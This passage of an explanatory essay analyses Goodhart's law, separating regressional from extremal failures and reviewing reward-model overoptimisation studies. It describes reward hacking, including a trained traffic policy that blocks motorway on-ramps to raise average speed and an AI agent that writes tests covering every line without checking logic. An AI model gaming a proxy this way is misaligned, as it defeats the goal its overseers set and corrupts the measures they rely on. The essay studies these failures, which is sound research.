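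Elizabeth would reserve the term "extremal Goodhart" for cases where the signal or the value stays within its familiar range but the signal no longer tracks the value. Artificial sweeteners are an example, since they taste as sweet as sugar but supply almost no calories. This nearly reverses Garrabrant's emphasis on extremes, because a sweetener is a second cause of sweetness that operates at ordinary levels of sweetness.

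The criterion excludes less than it seems to, because bad outcomes are often familiar. Wadlow's height was unprecedented, but being bad at basketball is common. Our ancestors also had poor health, even if too much sugar seldom caused it. If a familiar level of the goal is enough, both cases meet the criterion.

Garrabrant replied that the example works because a Twinkie would have benefited our ancestors. Sugar was good for people while it was scarce, and by pursuing it they ended that scarcity.

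The reply helps identify when optimisation is to blame, but it doesn't establish a separate mechanism. Suppose one person eats too much sugar because they seek it out, and another because a food company changed a recipe without telling anyone. The sugar harms both in the same way, even though only the first person was harmed by pursuing it.

Under Garrabrant's definition, what counts as extreme also depends on what someone has observed. In the height example, about one person in 300,000 is above 5. A coach who has seen 1,000 candidates has a 0.3% chance of having met one. A medical registry covering 100 million people would include about 340, over 90% of them with the disorder, so an analyst with access to it would know that average ability falls above a height of about 4. The same very tall candidate is therefore an extremal case for the coach but an ordinary one for the analyst.

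The distinction is still meaningful despite this relativity. As with Garrabrant's circular boundary, someone who knows how the proxy relates to the goal can avoid the extremal loss but not the regressional one. However, this test also classifies the loss from the randomly malfunctioning scoring machine as extremal, since a coach who knew the machine's curve could avoid the highest scores. The machine's errors are due entirely to luck, so the test shows which losses knowledge can prevent but doesn't identify their cause.

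An earlier essay by Garrabrant, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, gave a definition that doesn't depend on an observer. Under this definition, proxy and goal are correlated on average, but the correlation may be stronger in some regions than in others, and selection focuses on one region. In its simplest example, the score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, each equally likely, and the true value equals the score except at 1,000, where it is 0. The correlation is 0.994, yet the highest-scoring option is tied for the lowest true value. This happens even if someone has seen all 1,001 options. Garrabrant later marked the essay as deprecated and recommended the taxonomy instead.

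### How little a correlation guarantees

A correlation does guarantee something when selection is weak. Let w be how many times as likely an option is under selection as under a random draw. In best-of-n, an option that beats a fraction F of all options has w = nF^(n−1), if there are no ties. The average of w is 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence, χ², which measures how far selection has changed the probabilities.

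Selection raises the average error by the covariance between w and the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If σ is the standard deviation of the error among unselected options, then

rise in average error ≤ σ√χ², where χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 for best-of-n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the divergence in the equivalent form (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

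Suppose that proxy and goal each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the proxy is normal. The error then has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. Subtracting the largest possible rise in error from the pick's average score gives the true value that the correlation guarantees:

| Options drawn (n) | Average score of the pick | Limit on the rise in error | Guaranteed average true value | Average true value if jointly normal |
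|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 0.05 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.14 | no gain guaranteed | 2.26 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the guarantee stops holding just after n = 53. Few proxies in real use have a correlation that high, and with weaker ones the guarantee stops holding at a smaller n.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a related bound for AI systems trained on a proxy. If r is the correlation and both quantities have a standard deviation of 1, then

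gain in true value ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

In the same example, this guarantees a gain of 0.71 at n = 10 and runs out after n = 57. No better argument could extend it, because for any larger n there are relations with a correlation of 0.9 under which best-of-n loses value. For n = 100, one of them is

V = 0.9U − 0.0665(w − 1 − 2.51U), where w = 100F^99.

In this relation, the true value stays close to the score up to a score of about 1.5. It is 1.5 at a score of 2, −0.9 at 2.5 and −2.6 at 3. Only 0.6% of options score above 2.5. The highest-scoring option has an average true value of 1.10 when picked from 10 options, −0.60 from 100 and −2.53 from 1,000. Luck plays no part in this, because the score completely determines the true value. In a joint normal distribution with the same correlation, luck does play a part, and the average true value keeps rising with the score. Someone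 who knows only that the correlation is 0.9 can't tell which of the two relations they have.

Laidlaw and colleagues define proxy failure relative to a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving. They call a measure a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy, which therefore makes explicit what counts as ordinary. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If selection were the only process, independent error could never cause reward hacking in this sense, because it can't take the true reward below the base policy's.

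They tested the definition in five simulated tasks. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted training on the proxy made the true reward lower than it was under that policy. In a traffic simulation, the true goal was to reduce commuting time and the proxy was average speed. The trained policy made self-driving cars block a motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved quickly while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. When the researchers penalised the chi-squared divergence from the situations and actions that arise under ordinary driving, the true reward improved to about −1,150.

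The traffic result can also be read as showing either that speed stops tracking commuting time at high speeds, or that high average speed has a second cause, blocked ramps, which human drivers almost never bring about. The bound holds under both readings because it depends only on how far behaviour has moved from the base policy. But it requires that the new policy do nothing that has zero probability under the base policy. If human drivers *never* blocked a ramp, the divergence would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

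### Other places to draw the line

Some classifications don't depend on the cause of the failure. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a failure regressional if the correlation between the proxy and the true outcome weakens under optimisation, and extremal if, past some threshold, more optimisation makes the true outcome worse. One of its extremal examples is an AI agent that is told to maximise test coverage and writes tests that run every line of code without checking any logic. This definition is easy to apply, but it classes every reversal as extremal, including those caused by independent error.

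Another commenter under Garrabrant's essay suggested the name "Nonlinear Goodhart", because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a limited range. The name suits the sugar example well. It also fits the Wadlow example under either reading, because a mixture of two straight lines can produce a bent average. Random malfunctions can also bend the average, so a bend doesn't rule out noise.

Neth classifies proxies by how people build them. A proxy may leave out some of what matters, combine the right things in too simple a formula, or measure something else that correlates with the goal. Height and the number in Garrabrant's 1,001-option example are both proxies of the last kind. So we can know how someone built a proxy without knowing whether its high scores disappoint because of luck, a second cause or a bend in the curve.

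*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, an essay Mateusz wrote at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, gives the classification that bears most directly on Wadlow. It attributes Goodhart failures to mistakes about a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. A person can be wrong about the structure (which variables matter and which arrows exist), the function (how strongly and in what way one variable affects another), or the randomness (how the chance components are distributed). These mistakes can arise because the person learned the diagram wrongly, because the world has changed since, or because the person's own intervention had effects that the diagram left out.

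Under this scheme, extremal Goodhart is a special case of a mistake about function. Regressional Goodhart occurs when an intervention affects the measurement directly as well as through the goal. The scheme therefore separates the two, but not by dividing noise from everything else. Underestimating how heavy an error's tail is would be a mistake about randomness, even though it can lead to a reversal.

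Mateusz also counts something as a Goodhart failure only if people would see, once they learned the outcome, that they should have acted differently. In the independent normal model, the top scorer is still the right pick, so by this standard the regressional shortfall alone is not a failure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* reaches the same conclusion.

The scheme classifies the two readings of Wadlow's case differently. If great height itself disables people, a coach who expected ability to keep rising was wrong about the function. If the disorder makes people tall and also directly harms their ability, the coach left a variable out of the diagram and was wrong about the structure. Mateusz notes that a missing variable can make the causal structure seem to have broken when the diagram was incomplete from the start. To correct the first mistake, the coach must learn how ability varies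 at great heights. Correcting the second requires learning to recognise the disorder, which the coach could begin doing with patients of ordinary height.

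## Observations that would tell the two apart

True value can rise with the score and then fall because of luck or because the relation between them breaks down. Seven further observations help to tell these causes apart. Most require labels, which are direct measurements of an option's true value.

### Score the selected options again

Suppose the coach gives the top scorers the same test again. Part of each player's error is luck, which varies between tests, and part comes from fixed features of the player. Averaged over many players, the first score minus the second measures the luck, and the second score minus the true value measures the fixed part.

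With the machine that malfunctions at random in 1% of tests, the highest scorer among 1,000 candidates has an average score of about 15 and an average true value of 0.24. When these top scorers are tested again, they average 0.24, so the whole excess was luck. In the earlier example of a curve with too few terms, the score was t and the true value was t − 0.02t³. An option with t = 8 scores 8 on every test, although its true value is −2.24.

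Nearly every measurement contains some luck, so a drop in the second score proves little. How much of the excess remains matters more, but a remaining excess doesn't prove that the failure is extremal. Scoring again detects only chance in the measurement, and regressional error can have other sources. A seven-footer is just as tall when measured again, yet is usually worse at basketball than their height suggests because ability also depends on other traits, which is Lewis's regressional effect. The error in the second score must also be independent of the error in the first, which it won't be if the same judge brings the same prejudices to both tests.

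### Predict the tail from ordinary cases

One can estimate the relation between score and true value, along with the error distribution, from ordinary cases, use them to predict the true value at high scores, and then check the prediction by labeling some high scorers. If luck is the only problem and the distribution is unchanged, the prediction should hold. In Garrabrant's example with a circular boundary, the ordinary relation predicts a true value of 3.6 at a score of 4.5, but the actual average is 1.98.

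A failed prediction can also mean that the analyst underestimated the errors. An average player with an error of 10 scores 10, so a coach who labels only players scoring between −3 and 3 never sees that error. Malfunctions affect 1% of all tests but only about 0.2% of those with scores in this range, where they look like ordinary errors.

It is better to choose players of ordinary *true value*, test them many times and keep every score. If the error is independent, their scores are as likely to contain huge errors as anyone else's. With a 1% malfunction rate, 300 tests have a 95% chance of including at least one malfunction. If a prediction based on these scores still fails, the error probably isn't independent.

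### Compare the selected options with the baseline

Error that is independent of the true value can't take selection below the baseline, so a clear fall below it rules out such error, but not error whose size depends on the true value. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated true values spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, with normally distributed error that was larger for worse options. In the version with the most error, the average true value of the pick peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 at n = 512. The peak can't have been above 1.73, so the average ended below the baseline of 0. The error still averaged zero at every true value, and its size followed one smooth rule throughout.

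The comparison must use random picks from the same pool of options, and a result above the baseline does little to tell the two apart. Suppose two relations between score and true value differ only among the top one in 10,000 scores. Gui and colleagues show that the average true value of the highest-scoring option out of 100 then differs between them by at most 1% of the range of possible true values. They also prove that measuring a best-of-n curve up to any finite n cannot rule out a fall at larger n.

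### Add labels, first in the ordinary range and then in the tail

The measured true value of high scorers may differ from the predicted value. As in the fertiliser examples, more labels in the ordinary range close this gap if it comes from sampling error, but not if the relation between score and true value changes beyond that range.

An analyst can detect model insufficiency by fitting both a straight line and a flexible curve as the labels accumulate. If the gap closes only for the flexible curve, the straight line was too simple.

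If neither fit improves until the analyst labels high scorers, the labels from the ordinary range lacked important information. A change in regime could explain this, but so could independent error with a heavy tail, because labels at ordinary scores leave out the largest errors. Enough labels in the tail will correct the average prediction whatever the cause, so the first stage of the test, before high scorers are labeled, is more informative.

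### Estimate how heavy the error's tail is

The usual tool for this is the Hill estimator, which assumes that the tail follows a power law. The chance of an error above t then shrinks as 1/t^α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. To use the estimator, sort the errors from the largest, X₁, downwards, choose a number k, and compute

H = (1/k) × [ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + ln(X₂/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)].

H estimates 1/α because, under a power law, the natural logarithm of the ratio between an error and the threshold it exceeds averages 1/α. For example, if the five largest errors are 40, 25, 20, 16 and 12.5, and the threshold is the sixth largest, 10, then H is 0.74, which gives an α of about 1.4.

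The standard error of H is roughly H/√k, or 0.33 in this example, so α could plausibly be from 0.7 to 11. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) suggests using at least about 20 values above the threshold. If those are the top 1%, the coach needs 2,000 measured errors. A lower threshold supplies more values, but it includes ordinary errors that needn't follow a power law. The paper also notes that adding a constant to every value changes the estimate. Adding 10 to each error in the example lowers H to 0.45, although it doesn't change which option wins.

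The estimator also gives a positive number when there is no power law, as *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) points out. For normally distributed errors, H is about 0.29 when computed from the top 10% and 0.13 from the top 1%. With 200 errors and k = 20, 0.29 is indistinguishable from the H expected for a power law with α = 3, which is 0.33 with a standard error of 0.07. The estimator can also make a heavy tail look lighter than it is. According to *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, in samples of typical size, an estimated α of about 3 may come from a distribution whose true α is about 1.8.

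Analysts therefore plot H for many values of k and look for a level stretch. If H keeps falling towards zero as k shrinks, the tail is probably lighter than a power law. But H also tends to zero for log-normal errors, which are heavy-tailed. To separate these from normal errors, Gui and colleagues suggest taking only options with a low true value and plotting the logarithm of the share that score above t. As t rises, the curve steepens for normal errors, becomes straight for exponential ones and flattens for heavy-tailed ones, including log-normal. This plot also needs many extreme scores.

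Even a reliable finding that the errors are heavy-tailed doesn't show that they come from luck. In the cubic example, if the trait t is normally distributed, the error 0.02t³ is heavy-tailed, although t determines it completely. We also can't simply use the scores' tails to judge the errors' tails, because Kwa and colleagues note that a light-tailed score could in principle combine a heavy-tailed error with a heavy-tailed true value, though they consider this unusual.

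### Reach the same score by different routes

If the relation between score and true value fails for one feature in particular, as it could under extremal Goodhart, an option's error will depend heavily on which features gave it its score. It shouldn't depend on them if the error is independent chance, as in regressional Goodhart.

Suppose the cubic example has a second trait, w, that adds equally to the score and the true value. The score is t + w and the true value is t − 0.02t³ + w. Three options that each score 8 then have different true values: 7.84 when t = 2 and w = 6, 6.72 when t = 4 and w = 4, and −2.24 when t = 8 and w = 0. Comparing equally tall people with and without a pituitary disorder would apply the same test to Wadlow's case.

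Differences between routes can also come from the pools of options. In the independent normal model with s = 1, options that score 4 have an average true value of 2 if the average for their whole pool is 0, but 3 if the pool's average is 2. The pools should therefore start with similar true values. The routes should also differ in the options' own features, not in how well they were measured. Otherwise a working machine and a malfunctioning one would count as different routes, even though the malfunctions are independent of ability.

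Finding no difference doesn't rule out an extremal failure either. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a change in regime, the change depends only on the score, so every route to a given score leads to the same true value.

### See whether the turning point moves with the noise

Changing the noise should move the score at which true value starts to fall if noise causes the fall, but not if the cause is a physical limit or a limit on which options are possible. For example, averaging more plots gives a more precise yield for each dose of fertiliser but doesn't change the dose that poisons the soil. Changing the instrument would also distinguish the two wind examples in Manheim and Garrabrant. An anemometer built for stronger winds would move a break caused by the old instrument's limit, but not one caused by the top of the atmospheric boundary layer.

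Gui and colleagues analyse a case in which the true value is 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the error is heavy-tailed (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). By their formulas, the expected true value peaks at a score of 2.3. Tripling the noise moves the peak to 5.7, but the best n is 11 in both cases, because the extra noise spreads out all the scores and the peak stays at nearly the same rank. Someone who watched only the best n would wrongly conclude that the limit was fixed. When the noise is small compared with the variation in true value, the best n does move. In a simulation with a slightly heavier tail, it rose from 12 to 32 as the correlation between score and true value rose from 0.5 to 0.95.

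Noise can also make a fixed limit appear to move. If extreme options are rare, many readings just above the limit come from options just below it, so the true value seems to start falling at a higher reading. It is safer to plot the true value against an accurate measurement of the quantity that has the limit, such as the dose.

### What each case predicts

The table assumes that independent error is random measurement error, drawn anew for each measurement. "Light-tailed" here means log-concave, which excludes the malfunctioning machine, and "heavy-tailed" means heavy enough that the true value of the selected items returns to the baseline.

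| Observation | Light-tailed independent error | Heavy-tailed independent error | Model insufficiency | Change in regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score of the selected options | Falls to the true value on average | Falls to the true value on average | Excess returns | Excess returns |
| Prediction of the tail from ordinary cases | Holds | Holds only if the data include the largest errors | Fails for the simple model | Fails |
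| Selected options against the baseline | Above | Above, then back towards it | Can be below | Can be below |
| More labels at ordinary scores | Close the gap | May not close it | Close it if the model is flexible enough | Don't close it |
| Tail of the error | Light | Heavy | Either | Either |
| Same score by different routes | Same true value | Same true value | Differs if the model fails on only some routes | Same if the break depends only on the score, otherwise can differ |
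| Score at which true value starts to fall | None | Moves with the noise | Stays | Stays at the limit |

Real cases often combine several columns, as the circular-boundary example does.

### Whether remedies divide the cases in the same way

People can't reliably classify a failure by which remedy works. Garrabrant suggests taking the highest score in regressional cases and holding back in extremal ones, but holding back also helps in regressional cases with some kinds of independent error.

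Quantilization is one way of holding back. The table gives the average true value of a random pick from the top fraction when the coach's machine always works and when it malfunctions in 1% of tests:

| Fraction to pick from | Machine always works | Machine malfunctions at random |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| Top 2% | 1.71 | 1.45 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.17 |

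A smaller fraction is always better when the machine works, but with random malfunctions the top 2% is a much better choice than the top 0.1%, even though all the error is luck. Quantilization still requires choosing a sensible fraction. Kwa and colleagues point out that their model of selection above a threshold can also describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable options.

Capping the score works similarly. If the coach treats every score above 3 as a tie and breaks ties at random, the winner is a random pick from the top 2%. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap does harm when the true value is heavy-tailed. For example, an AI system that trades shares would have no reason to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

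*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how strongly it favours high-scoring responses. It generates many responses to a prompt and estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is by applying a version of the Hill estimator to each score's distance from the maximum. It then picks a response using weights that lie between an exponential and a linear function of the score. At one setting, the exponential rule makes a response with the maximum score of 1 about 148 times as likely as one scoring 0.5, while the linear rule makes it only 1.8 times as likely. The method moves towards the linear rule when the tail is heavy, but by a heavy tail Hsu and colleagues mean that many responses score close to the maximum, not that the error is heavy-tailed. They caution that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 responses, and that scores falling into several clusters can distort it.

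In some extremal cases, taking the highest score is still the best choice, as in the earlier example where the true value drops once and then keeps rising.

Telling the two apart by which remedy works depends on whether the true value still rises at the scores that selection reaches, whatever the cause. Gui and colleagues base a stopping rule on this. If the average true value has a single peak as the score rises, it also has a single peak as the number of draws, n, rises, so one can stop at the first n where an extra draw no longer helps.

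Scoring the finalists again comes closer to separating cases by mechanism, because it reveals most random malfunctions but not errors that come from an option's own features.

### What scores and true values alone can't settle

Suppose the machine never malfunctions at random, but misreads the 1% of players who move in an unusual way. Each of these players has a fixed error, unrelated to ability and drawn from the same wide distribution as before. With one score and one true value per player, the data look exactly as they did when malfunctions were random, however large the sample. The true value peaks at the same score and then falls by the same amount, and the errors have the same tail.

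The regressional explanation is that the top scorers were lucky on the day, while the extremal explanation is that nearly all of them are an unusual kind of player for whom the score is a poor measure.

Retesting the players can separate the two explanations. On the second test, those with the top scores average 0.24 if the malfunctions were random, but about 15 if the machine misreads them every time. Comparing players who reach the same high score with and without the unusual movement also separates the explanations, as does averaging ten tests per player to reduce the noise. If the malfunctions are random, the average true value then stays between about 2.3 and 2.5 for scores from 3.5 to 6, and the steep fall disappears. If the machine misreads the same players every time, the true value still drops almost to zero by a score of 5. Each of these checks uses information that a curve of true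 value against score doesn't contain: a repeated measurement, a record of how the score arose, or a deliberate change in the noise.

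## What measurements on reward models show

Researchers can test these ideas with reward models, which predict which of two answers a person will prefer. They can use a large "gold" model as the goal and train a smaller model as the proxy, using preference labels from the gold model, so that they know the true value of every answer.

### A gold model and its proxies

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained the proxies on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised for the proxy score using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to write high-scoring answers. With both methods, the average gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

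One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary this much, so the rise and fall is clear only in averages over many prompts.

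Gao and colleagues measured the strength of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.9 at n = 100 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. If R is the gain in gold score over the baseline, these curves fitted well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* bases its best-of-n formula on results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their curves bent downwards more slowly.

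### Reading α and β as two kinds of Goodhart

Gao and colleagues interpreted the two terms using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. The proxy score grows roughly linearly with d, and they attributed the gap between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They expected β to come mostly from extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and strong optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

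There is good reason to connect α with the regressional effect. If proxy and gold scores were jointly normal with correlation r, and gold scores had variance 1, the gain from best-of-n would be between 1.30rd and 1.35rd for every n from 10 to 60,000. This is almost linear in d, with β close to zero.

The case for calling β extremal is weaker. Under Gao and colleagues' regressional formula, which assumes independent noise that is either normal or confined to a narrow range, the gold score cannot fall. It did fall, so they concluded that either the noise violated those assumptions or another kind of Goodhart contributed. They favoured the second explanation but did not measure the noise, although they could have, since they had a gold score for every answer.

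A positive β shows only that the curve bends. The skill test that malfunctions at random would have a positive β too, although all its errors are luck. Independent exponential errors can also bend the curve by making the true value level off.

A fall below the baseline would rule out independent noise. The best-of-n formula predicts such a fall, since R is negative when d exceeds α/β. But α/β is twice the distance at which R peaks, so a curve that peaks at n = 100 returns to the baseline only at about n = 5 million. A curve would have to peak by about n = 32 to return to the baseline by n = 60,000. For most curves, then, the fall below the baseline is an extrapolation from the formula.

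The reinforcement-learning results also fit the interpretation less well. In the joint normal case, α is proportional to the correlation between proxy and gold scores, so a more accurate proxy should have a larger α. α changed with proxy size in best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size, and only β varied. Either proxies of very different sizes were equally noisy, which seems unlikely, or β included some of the effect of noise.

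When the results came out, a reader similarly doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly. Leo Gao replied that one part of regressional Goodhart, the noise that meets the formula's assumptions, does separate cleanly, but he agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

### Whether retraining could separate them

Developers often collect new comparisons during training and use them to retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement-learning formula implies if training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

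R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k and leaves the α term unchanged. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 20, one round gains 5.0 and four rounds gain 12.0. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues left testing both assumptions to later work.

Confirming the prediction would not show that β is extremal. Retraining helps if the old proxy fails on unfamiliar answers, because the new comparisons include such answers. But it could also help if the cause is independent, heavy-tailed error, because a new proxy makes new errors, much as firms in Denrell and colleagues' simulation drew new luck in every period.

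A trained reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring the winners again with the same proxy can't show whether luck raised their scores. Gao and colleagues' labels added no luck either, because the answer with the higher gold score always won the comparison. Luck enters through training, for instance in which comparisons the proxy sees. The nearest equivalent of retesting a basketball player is to score the winning answers with a second proxy trained on different comparisons. If the excess disappears, it came from the first proxy's training, but if it remains, both proxies share the same mistake.

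Two of their other findings fit the sparse-data view. Proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores and had smaller reversals. Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with equal accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If so, much of a proxy's behaviour at high scores can be predicted from its behaviour at ordinary scores.

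### Whether the scores have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

Pythia's scores for random sequences and Starling's scores for Llama's text were roughly normal. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify, because their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's and one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range, but normal data can also produce that. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama results because nobody uses a model that writes random tokens.

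Sampling rarely finds the most extreme scores, so the study also ran a search that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored only 2.24, and Llama would almost never write it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. Taking the best of about 1.7 million answers gives the same divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, but it found no way to reach huge scores at low KL divergence.

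If Gao and colleagues' proxies also had light-tailed errors, independent heavy-tailed noise could not explain their reversals. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and true value are dependent. Answers with large proxy errors may have features that raise the proxy score and lower the gold model's score.

That conclusion depends on several steps that nobody has checked. The two teams studied different reward models, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies in the earlier study may have had heavy-tailed errors. They also measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors, because they had no true values.

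Light tails don't rule out every reversal caused by independent noise either, since the randomly malfunctioning skill test also has light-tailed errors. If a reward model malfunctioned on 1% of answers, a sample of 16,000 would contain about 160 malfunctions, probably enough to notice. If it malfunctioned on one answer in 10,000, the sample would contain only one or two, while best-of-n with n = 60,000 would usually encounter several.

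### How the peak grows with more data

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design on a larger scale. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

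Aouad and colleagues model the gold scores of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. On average, the highest of 2M draws is at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. So no selection method can gain much more than this from M comparisons, and they prove that some methods come within a constant factor of it. The KL divergence K also limits the gain, to σ√(2K).

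The theory therefore predicts that the peak gold score grows in line with √log M. They compared this prediction with three alternatives, using the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and best-of-n. R² is the share of the variation in peak scores that each formula explains, and in the noisy case about a third of the labels differed from the accurate ones:

| Peak grows in line with | R², accurate labels | R², noisy labels |
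|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

Growth in line with M or √M clearly doesn't fit the data, but for this proxy the data aren't enough to distinguish √log M from log M, because each fit has ten data points and a free intercept, and the two curves have similar shapes over this range. For the two larger proxies with accurate labels, statistical tests favoured √log M.

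These results are consistent with the regressional account of how high the peak gets. The best achievable score grows as if someone were choosing among normal variables with limited, noisy information, so explaining it doesn't require a breakdown at extreme scores. But the fit doesn't show that the gold scores are normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted them for four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side.

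The theory doesn't explain why the gold score falls after the peak. In the proofs, the proxy score of a response is its expected gold score given all the comparisons. Optimising for such a proxy yields, on average, exactly the gold score it predicts, so more optimisation may stop raising the gold score but can't lower it. A real proxy whose gold score falls must therefore predict gold scores less well than its data allow. The cause could be noise that the proxy doesn't correct for, or a learned rule that fails on unfamiliar responses. The fits can't distinguish between these causes because they use only the highest point of each curve.

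### Errors of right and wrong answers

Work on problems with checkable answers comes closer to measuring the error itself. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the spread of scores among right answers, or among wrong ones, is also the spread of the errors. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 responses to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems.

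Across 18 combinations of reward model, problem set and language model, right answers always had the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers varied more in 16. When Yano and colleagues looked at individual problems, they found both patterns together in 71% of cases. The error in these reward models is therefore not independent of the true value.

If both groups' scores are normal, this is enough to cause a reversal. Write μ for a group's average score and σ for its standard deviation, with c for correct and w for wrong. With a few responses, the higher average of the right answers decides the winner. With many, the wider spread of the wrong answers does. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at about

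n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The turning point can come early or be too far away to reach. For mathematics answers by the language model Pythia-12B, it is at about 40 responses when calculated from the average figures for a reward model called RAMO, and beyond 10³⁰ when calculated from the figures for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In both cases, each group's errors follow a single normal distribution across the whole range of scores, including the highest.

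The variances probably overstate the danger, though. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side than on the high side. Some of the extra variance therefore comes from wrong answers with very low scores, which best-of-n with a large n almost never picks.

The results for accuracy are mixed too. With Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model, Yano and colleagues found that average accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. On the problems they classed as reward hacking, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. That fall is partly luck, because 8,192 responses drawn from a pool of 10,000 nearly always include one of the few highest-scoring responses, so the result for any one problem depends on whether those few happen to be right.

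### The top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues directly measured the correctness of high-scoring responses. They used public data with 32 responses to each prompt, covering 13 reward models and five tasks. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they compared the correctness of the four highest-scoring responses with the average for the same prompt. In 59 combinations, the top four were no worse than average. The six exceptions were all in one task, writing short Python programs.

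Three of these six failed in a way that independent error can't explain. Accuracy was highest with no selection and fell as n grew, by 16.5 percentage points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B.

These three cases are not good examples of extremal Goodhart either. If the program that a reward model scores higher out of two is worse on average than a random one, the model already scores the wrong program above the right one more often than not in ordinary pairs, so the fault shows up without extreme scores. A fourth model, Eurus-RM-7B, is closer to the extremal pattern. Its accuracy peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 points by n = 32, though even n = 32 is very weak selection.

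Gui and colleagues also tested which measurements predict where a limit on n will help. The correctness of the top four responses scored 0.98 as a predictor, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of ordinary right–wrong pairs that the reward model ranks correctly scored 0.97. In these data, then, failures at the top mostly occurred where ranking was poor in general.

The spread of the highest reward-model scores, measured without any true values, scored only 0.36. This matters for Kwa and colleagues' evidence because they also had only reward-model scores. They found light tails in a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, and a Starling model of the same size was among the worst at judging programs.

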